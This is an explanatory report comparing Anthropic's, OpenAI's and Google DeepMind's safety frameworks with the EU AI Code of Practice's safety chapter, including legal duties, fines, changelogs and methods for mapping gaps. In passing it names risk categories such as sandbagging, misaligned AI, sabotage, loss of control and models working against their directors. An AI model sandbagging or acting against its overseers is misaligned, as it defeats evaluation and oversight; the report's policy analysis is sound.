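# How AI developers' safety frameworks compare with the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

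## What the Code's safety chapter requires and of whom

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It gives them one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, the Act's word for companies that put a model on the market under their own name. The Safety and Security chapter (the safety chapter) is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models. These providers are to look for risks of large-scale harm, judge whether those risks are acceptable,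 and reduce those that are not.

Before the Code existed, several of these companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published safety frameworks, which are company policies on how they test their models for severe risks and what safeguards they apply. A company writes its own framework and can change it. The safety chapter spells out duties that the AI Act already imposes. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, can check a signatory's conduct against the chapter. The frameworks and the chapter overlap, and comparing them shows how much the chapter adds to what the companies had already promised.

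### Which models count as having systemic risk

EU legislators reserved the heaviest duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* includes the definition of systemic risk alongside Article 55 of the Act. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. That impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

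The definition depends heavily on the word "specific". In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting say they understood the core of the definition to be risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that reading, the definition excludes any harm that much weaker models could cause equally well, however serious it is.

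*Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online text, sets out two routes to the classification. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, as measured by technical tools such as benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model that it judges equivalent in capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Because capabilities are hard to measure and easy to dispute, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating point operations (elementary arithmetic steps).

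A provider can contest the presumption only in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may include arguments that the model does not pose systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

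The chairs wrote the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under its rules. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. They also warned that the compute threshold was becoming outdated. A handful of models exceeded it when the Act passed, but estimates suggested that hundreds would do so within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, create a fast way to contest the presumption it creates, explore criteria other than compute, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks at the frontier of capability.

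Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the 10^25 threshold as an initial one that should change with technology, and Article 51 empowers the European Commission to amend it. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the same figure. On paper, the duties may therefore reach well beyond the companies for which the drafters designed the chapter, and a smaller developer could face requirements modelled on the largest laboratories.

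### Four duties and ten commitments

Article 55(1) imposes four duties on every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code:

- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, from the model's development, release or use;
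- to track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These duties leave much open, including how much testing the Act requires and what level of risk a provider may accept. The safety chapter addresses these gaps with ten commitments, each divided into numbered Measures that give the details. The table follows the full text reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025).

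| No. | Commitment | What the signatory does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and Security Framework | It writes, applies and updates a state-of-the-art document on how it manages systemic risk, and notifies the AI Office of it. |
| 2 | Systemic risk identification | It follows a structured process to find the systemic risks a model poses, and develops scenarios for each. |
| 3 | Systemic risk analysis | It studies each risk through background information, model evaluations, risk modelling and estimates, and keeps monitoring after release. |
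| 4 | Systemic risk acceptance determination | It sets criteria for acceptable risk, judges the model by them, and decides on that basis whether to go ahead. |
| 5 | Safety mitigations | It applies safeguards throughout the model's life to keep systemic risks acceptable. |
| 6 | Security mitigations | It protects the model against theft, leaks and unauthorised access, unless a more capable model is already free to download. |
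| 7 | Safety and Security Model Reports | It reports to the AI Office on the model and its risk management before release, and keeps the report current. |
| 8 | Systemic risk responsibility allocation | It assigns clear responsibility for systemic risk at all levels of the organisation, provides resources, and promotes a healthy risk culture. |
| 9 | Serious incident reporting | It tracks, documents and reports serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. |
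| 10 | Additional documentation | It records how it carries out the chapter and, where necessary, publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports. |

Commitments 6 and 9 stay close to the wording of the Act. Others go further into a company's internal workings, requiring a written framework, acceptance criteria fixed in advance, a report before release and defined responsibilities within the company. Article 55(1) mentions none of these. The additions turn general duties into documents and decisions that an official can ask to see.

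Of the Code's safety requirements, the framework under Commitment 1 is the most similar to the policies companies had already published. Measure 1.1 lists what it must contain, including when the signatory will run extra tests, the criteria for acceptable risk, and the safeguards needed at each level of risk. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

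The chapter's recitals, the statements of principle that open it, allow some flexibility. The depth of assessment and reporting should depend on the size of the risk, smaller companies should be able to comply in simpler ways, and alternative methods should be recognised where a provider can demonstrate that they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. But signatories also accept that they will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

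### The assessment cycle

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory implements its framework through a light process that runs continuously and a more thorough one that it carries out at set times.

The light layer covers the model's whole life, including its development. The signatory runs quick evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points it has chosen and justified beforehand. It can define these by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, or changes in who can use the model or what tools the model can use. After release, it also uses what it learns from monitoring and serious incidents. For example, if a developer tests a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens each time the training compute doubles, and the score suddenly jumps, the developer should broaden or deepen its assessment, or go straight to the full process.

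The full process has four steps:

1. The signatory identifies the systemic risks that stem from the model.
2. It analyses each of them.
3. It determines whether the risks are acceptable under the criteria in its framework.
4. If they are not, it adds safety or security mitigations and starts again from step 1.

Returning to the first step matters because a safeguard may work less well than planned or leave a related risk untouched. The signatory can reuse any earlier assessment that still applies to the model. It must complete the full process at least once before placing the model on the market, and again whenever certain conditions arise under Measure 7.6, which governs updates to the Model Report.

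The chapter addresses models rather than finished products, but signatories agree that their assessments will also consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software others may build the model into and the computing power available when it runs. Both affect what the model can do and how well safeguards hold.

The signatory makes the judgement at step 3 using criteria it has written itself. The AI Office learns of the result through the Model Report. Whether the cycle restrains a signatory therefore depends heavily on how demanding its criteria are.

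### What following the Code gives a provider

Commentators sometimes credit the Code with a "presumption of conformity". In EU product law that phrase means that authorities must treat a product as compliant unless they can show otherwise. Article 55(2) gives the Code no such effect. It offers providers three ways to meet their burden of showing compliance:

- They may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance", until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request.
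- They may comply with a harmonised standard, and this does bring a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duties in question.
- They may do neither, in which case they must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

The Code's objectives likewise state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". EU legislators settled the matter when they amended the Act in July 2026. A recital to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A signatory that follows every Measure has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find that it has broken the law.

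Signing still has advantages. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, so signatories do not have to devise and defend their own method. The Commission promises them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes. It must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, although the Act does not specify that this will always lower the fine.

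A company that declines to sign must still fulfil all four duties, but it cannot use the Code as a ready-made way to prove that it does. Most large developers have signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

### Dates and fines

The Commission confirmed its approval of the Code on 1 August 2025, as Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025) records. The AI Act's duties began to apply the next day to any provider placing a new general-purpose model on the EU market. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply under Article 111(3), which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* copies from the EU's legal database. The later deadline applies to all three models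 that the drafting chairs named as typical cases, because they were already on sale by then.

The Commission could not impose fines for the first year. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the article on fines for their providers applied only from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. From that date the Commission could also demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require risk mitigation. It can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

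The 2026 amendments did not change this timetable. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Their best-known effect was to delay the rules for "high-risk AI systems" to December 2027 and August 2028. Those systems are a separate category that covers uses of AI in regulated products and other sensitive areas. Legislators did not amend the articles on classification, the four duties, fines or the grace period for older general-purpose models.

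The legislators removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a form of binding secondary legislation. The Commission assesses whether the code covers the legal duties and publishes its conclusion. The legislators reasoned that the Code does not need such formal approval because its legal force is modest and it creates no presumption of conformity.

Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may do so when a provider intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to a model, or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that the conduct also breached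 the Act. The provider has a right to be heard before the Commission imposes a fine, and the Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The European Commission presents fines as a later resort. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it says its first tool of choice is the "technical compliance dialogues" that the AI Office had held with providers since 2025. It expected to continue and perhaps intensify them after August 2026, and to use its new powers where dialogue was not enough.

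## The developer documents being compared

A developer's safety framework usually centres on conditional promises. The developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and states which safeguards it will have in place before it releases a model with that ability or, in some cases, before it trains the model further. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September of that year.

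### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. No authority enforces the commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

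By 2025 twelve companies had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and Google DeepMind released its first version a few days before the summit. The Paris deadline seems to have influenced others, since Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in February 2025, xAI in draft. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and later the Code, but was not among the twelve.

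Legislators then borrowed from these policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The framework that the Code requires under Commitment 1 is therefore partly a legal version of what companies had already developed.

### Three voluntary policies

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy opens with a table of four capability thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research in key fields. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it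 does not regard as hard commitments. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The governance rules include a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures. Earlier versions relied on AI Safety Levels, numbered sets of controls that Anthropic had to have ready before a model crossed the matching threshold. Anthropic now uses the levels only to describe safeguards it already has.

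The strictest rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) apply to three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical threshold, for abilities that create unprecedented new routes to such harm. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and at the Critical level it requires such safeguards during development too. Five less mature areas, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), are "Research Categories" with looser rules. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee. Version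 2 dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a new version is coming.

Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Several levels concern misuse, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or, since version 3.0, harmful manipulation. Others concern the automation of AI research, and the company also describes how it would deal with a model that works against the people directing it. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations", meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level. When a model reaches one, the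 company applies security measures and prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind released version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, and it was the current version in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of company policies.

### The compliance frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and gave developers a second legal reason to write a framework. It requires developers of the most capable models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It also sets rules for incident reporting, protects whistleblowers, and exempts smaller companies. Anthropic endorsed the law, arguing that it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as models improved or competition grew.

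Signatories to the Code give the AI Office access to their frameworks and publish a summary only where necessary, while California's SB 53 requires developers to publish the full framework. A developer can therefore use one published text as its full framework in California and its summary in Europe, as OpenAI has done with its new document.

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53. In the framework, Anthropic sorts model capabilities into tiers for each risk and explains how it protects model weights and responds to incidents. The company's announcement presents the framework as the compliance document for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and does not mention the Code.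 The announcement's list of risks did not include harmful manipulation, which is one of the four risks that the Code names for every signatory. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) had included it in its account of the framework, which suggests that the company has European duties in mind as well.

OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was more explicit about the law. It was written to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. The document serves as the framework required by California's SB 53 and as the public summary, for the EU, of a fuller Safety and Security Framework. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

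| Document | Date | Risks covered | Laws answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Voluntary, though it "may serve some regulatory requirements" |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements" |
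| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control | SB 53 and the Code |

Other developers had one framework each when the Future of Life Institute made its comparison in November 2025. Meta had version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, dated 14 July 2025, and xAI had a Risk Management Framework dated 20 August 2025. The institute listed no such document for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Amazon's policy, from February 2025, is called the Frontier Model Safety Framework. Microsoft's policy, from the same month, has the same name as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework but is more than a year older and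 unconnected to it.

The Code does not require a company to write two documents. Soon after the Code was published, METR (2025) released a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the safety chapter and secondarily on what existing company policies had in common. METR cautioned that the sample might not fully adhere to the Code, but it combines both kinds of material in one document, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose to separate them.

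### Clearer duties or weaker promises

The best argument for keeping voluntary policies separate from compliance documents is that companies and legislators define danger differently. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's voluntary policy defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its compliance document covers any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, figures close to those in SB 53. A single document would have to include both definitions. Separation also lets a company adjust an experimental threshold without reopening a legal document. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research twice between April and July 2026, and says the threshold has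 been hard to apply.

OpenAI has kept its voluntary and legal documents less separate than this argument supposes. The Frontier Governance Framework uses "systemic risk" for both the EU's concept and California's catastrophic risk, so a reader often cannot tell which law a given commitment is meant to satisfy. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment, and it copies several risk tiers almost word for word from the voluntary thresholds. When OpenAI finishes rewriting the Preparedness Framework, it will have to revise the Frontier Governance Framework too, or the two will no longer match.

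A more suspicious reading is that having a separate legal text makes it easier for a company to soften its voluntary promises. The timing of Anthropic's changes fits this reading. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Its earlier versions also committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise two months after publishing its compliance framework. It still recommends strict safeguards for the industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

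Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem in which, if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make such arguments and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. These conditions are demanding, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether they hold.

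However, companies were loosening their policies well before they had separate legal documents. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its comprehensive evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025, before the Code was final and before California enacted SB 53. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. This somewhat overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, and the new version still requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. But OpenAI also added a clause allowing it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first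 judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Competition explains these changes better than the separation of legal documents from policies does, and it is also the reason Anthropic gives for its own changes.

The laws have pushed OpenAI and Anthropic to address risks that they had left out of their own policies, so the legal documents require more in scope than the suspicious reading implies. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its legal document now covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and has set no detailed tiers. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, but its compliance framework covers cyber offence.

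OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is weaker than its Preparedness Framework on what happens when a model becomes dangerous. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The highest cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework has almost the same definition, but OpenAI does not commit to a halt there. The Frontier Governance Framework is also weaker on testing than the Code, which expects signatories to run light evaluations at trigger points they have fixed in advance. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" carry them out. The fuller framework that OpenAI prepares for the EU could be stricter on both points, but outsiders cannot check.

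The voluntary threshold has already influenced what OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons why the company slowed down that summer. One of its models had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It did not cite the Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI weakened the Preparedness Framework in its rewrite, the public legal text would not replace what was lost.

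Anthropic has withdrawn its unconditional promise, but its models on the EU market are still subject to the Code's test of acceptable risk. Anthropic writes the criteria for that test itself.

### How developers record their revisions

Measure 1.3 of the Code requires a signatory to include a changelog with every update to its framework, explaining how and why the text has changed and giving a version number and date. The rule covers only the framework the signatory maintains under the Code. If that is a separate compliance document, the company can revise its better-known voluntary policy without a changelog.

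Anthropic keeps a detailed record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the differences from the previous version. The entries usually give reasons, including for changes that reduce a safeguard. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic stopped promising to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and promised to share them with at least 200 employees instead. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Other entries record stronger rules. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

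Even a complete changelog can be easy to miss. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Two months later, when Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have broken one of its earliest commitments. The newsletter later clarified that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF, although it had not highlighted the change on its version history page. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic now states that it decided "not to maintain" the commitment. On the version history page, Anthropic (2026) mentions only the replacement, a promise to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards.

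Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework changed more than any other update, but its entry in the version history is one of the shortest. Anthropic calls it "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a separate post for the changes and the reasoning. The version history page has marked-up comparisons for the three small updates that followed, but not for the rewrite. The old and new texts differ so much that a line-by-line comparison might have been little help. A list of the promises Anthropic removed would have been more useful, but Measure 1.3 of the Code does not clearly require one.

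OpenAI's changelog for version 2 of the Preparedness Framework describes the changes OpenAI considers key and gives reasons for many of them. Its reason for removing the "low" and "medium" levels, that they played no operational part in its work, is unconvincing because "medium" had been the ceiling for release. For the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within 30 days of a "material" update and to assess the framework at least once a year. The Code's changelog requirement, in Measure 1.3, applies to every update, material or not. The Code does not require signatories to publish the changelog, so OpenAI may be keeping a complete one for the AI Office.

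A company can also change its practice without revising its published framework. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. By the time it placed Astra at that level, it had announced a revision but was still linking to the 2025 version. Over the summer it had isolated its research systems more tightly and greatly expanded its monitoring of models in training, measures it described in blog posts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. Until it finishes, anyone who relies on the published framework and its changelog will have an outdated picture of how OpenAI handles its most dangerous models.

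## What counts as a gap and how comparisons are made

A crosswalk is a table that matches each requirement of one document to the relevant passages of another. Companies use crosswalks to find out how far an existing policy satisfies a new law or standard. They are common in cybersecurity, where one company may have to follow several overlapping sets of rules. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out a method for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Researchers have made similar comparisons for AI companies. Before the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors checked company statements against 42 safety practices that the UK government had proposed, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

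Much of the evidence on what company frameworks contained in 2025 comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The study scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, using a checklist drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It did not map the frameworks to the Code's requirements, so although many of its findings bear on the Code, a low score does not by itself mean that a company falls short of it.

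### How to build a crosswalk

Anyone comparing the Code with a company's documents first chooses which to start from. Starting from the Code reveals requirements that the company's documents don't meet, but it misses promises that the Code doesn't require, such as Anthropic's promise to publish every version of its voluntary policy in full. Finding those means starting from the company's documents and looking for matches in the Code.

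The next task is to split the Code into single requirements, because one sentence often contains several. For example, Measures 1.1 and 1.2 require a signatory to name the trigger points for its light tests, explain how it uses them, justify them, and run the tests. A signatory can do the first three in a published framework, but only records of testing can prove that it ran the tests. Anyone who treats the four as one requirement will have to give them a single verdict.

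The mapper then decides which developer documents count. In their first edition, in 2024, SaferAI's researchers used everything a company had made public. Stelling and colleagues counted only the frameworks, reasoning that a framework is a formal, continuing commitment, whereas a research paper or system card may describe something a company did once. Counting everything would also favour large companies that publish a lot, and system cards vary in detail even between models from the same developer. The choice affects the result most when a company has two frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead of its Frontier Compliance Framework because they found it more comprehensive. For a comparison with the Code, the compliance framework would be at least as relevant.

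Finding matching passages takes more than a word search because companies use their own terms. Anthropic's old rule on when to test depended on whether a model was "notably more capable", which it defined by computation and time. The mapper has to recognise this as a trigger point and judge how well it matches the requirement. NIST runs a catalogue of crosswalks that other organisations submit. *OLIR*, a page describing the catalogue, lists five possible relationships between two passages: they are equal, the first is a subset of the second, the first is a superset of the second, they intersect, or they are unrelated. Each relationship also gets a strength rating from 1 to 10. These categories are more informative than a tick or a cross because "subset" and "intersects" both mean that part of the requirement is missing.

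The Code's recitals give some guidance on close calls. They call for a "purposive interpretation", which means reading each Measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A company's promise can therefore match a requirement in different words, but a promise that repeats the requirement's words while defeating that aim should not count.

A second person should check the judgements, ideally by making their own without seeing the first set. SaferAI's procedure was a little weaker. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, another scored the fourth, and then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team discussed its disagreements until few remained, but did not report how often two people judged the same passage differently.

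Every entry also needs a date and a version number. NIST's catalogue does not automatically flag a crosswalk as out of date when one of its documents changes, and AI companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months.

### Five findings that people call a gap

The easiest kind of gap to establish is a requirement that a company's document does not mention at all. For example, none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined contained a promise to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. However, a signatory's unpublished framework may cover a subject that its public documents leave out.

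Vaguer wording differs from an omission because the company still addresses the subject, but outsiders cannot tell what would count as meeting its commitment. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Version 3.0 keeps the threshold but refers only to acceleration from "historical rates", so careful readers could disagree about whether a model has reached it.

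A promise can also be clear but cover too little. The roughly annual outside review in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, covered procedures but not whether the results were sound. Such a review only partly meets a requirement for an outside opinion on the risk itself.

Optional wording leaves a company free to do nothing. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. In the final version of August 2025, it wrote that it "may notify" them. xAI could handle an emergency the same way under either text, but only the draft gave outsiders grounds for complaint if xAI didn't notify law enforcement.

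Finally, a company may do something without promising to continue, and can then stop without announcing it. In a 2022 research paper, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for harms nobody has predicted. Anthropic's framework did not include the practice, and Stelling and colleagues doubted whether to credit it, since the paper might describe an experiment that Anthropic had since dropped. Under the Code, the remedy for this finding differs from those for the others, because the company may only need to write down what it already does.

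Companies also sometimes fail to do what their frameworks say. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which AI companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. Even a perfect match between a company's framework and the Code is therefore weak evidence of how the company behaves.

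A single score can cover several of these findings, which are different problems for a regulator. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI 50% each on whether the company would halt development if its safeguards proved inadequate. OpenAI firmly promised to halt, but did not promise to withdraw a model already in use. Meta's promise was also firm but applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down.

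Companies also have a legal reason to prefer soft wording. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, so each definite promise adds to the risk of a penalty. Some vagueness may instead reflect uncertainty about which safeguards will work. A crosswalk can show that the wording is vague, but not which of these reasons explains it.

### The SaferAI study

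Stelling and colleagues chose the twelve companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores in all, and published a reason and suggestions for improvement for each, with supporting quotations where they found any. The scale runs from 0%, for a subject the framework does not mention, to 100%, for exemplary treatment. A score of 25% means limited information, and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps.

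The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- identifying risks;
- analysing and evaluating them, including deciding how much risk to accept;
- treating them with security measures and other safeguards;
- governance, which covers responsibilities, audits, board oversight, workplace culture and transparency.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon both scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

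These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately demanding. The criteria come from a framework in which Campos and co-authors adapted risk management from established high-risk industries to advanced AI. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a field with only a few years of practice. To get a fairer idea of what is achievable now, they combined the best score any company had earned on each criterion. A company that adopted the best-scoring practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic.

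The 54% figure is useful because each part of it already exists in some company's framework, which makes it hard to argue that such promises are impossible. But a promise may be easier for one company to make than for another. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading in capabilities. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that a company far from the frontier may promise more freely because it does not expect to have to act on the promise soon.

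The main limitation for comparison with the Code is the set of criteria Stelling and colleagues used. In a footnote, they describe these criteria as similar to some of the Code's provisions and leave aligning or mapping the two to future work. Anthropic's 34% therefore does not mean that its framework met a third of the Code's requirements. The criteria are stricter than the Code on some subjects and slightly different on others.

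The researchers also scored whether a promise was present, not whether it was wise. A company could score well by clearly defining a capability threshold, even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. A company with careful internal practices would score badly if its public document was thin. The researchers published detailed reasons, but the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressing a subject is a matter of judgement, and it can be worth 25 points on a criterion.

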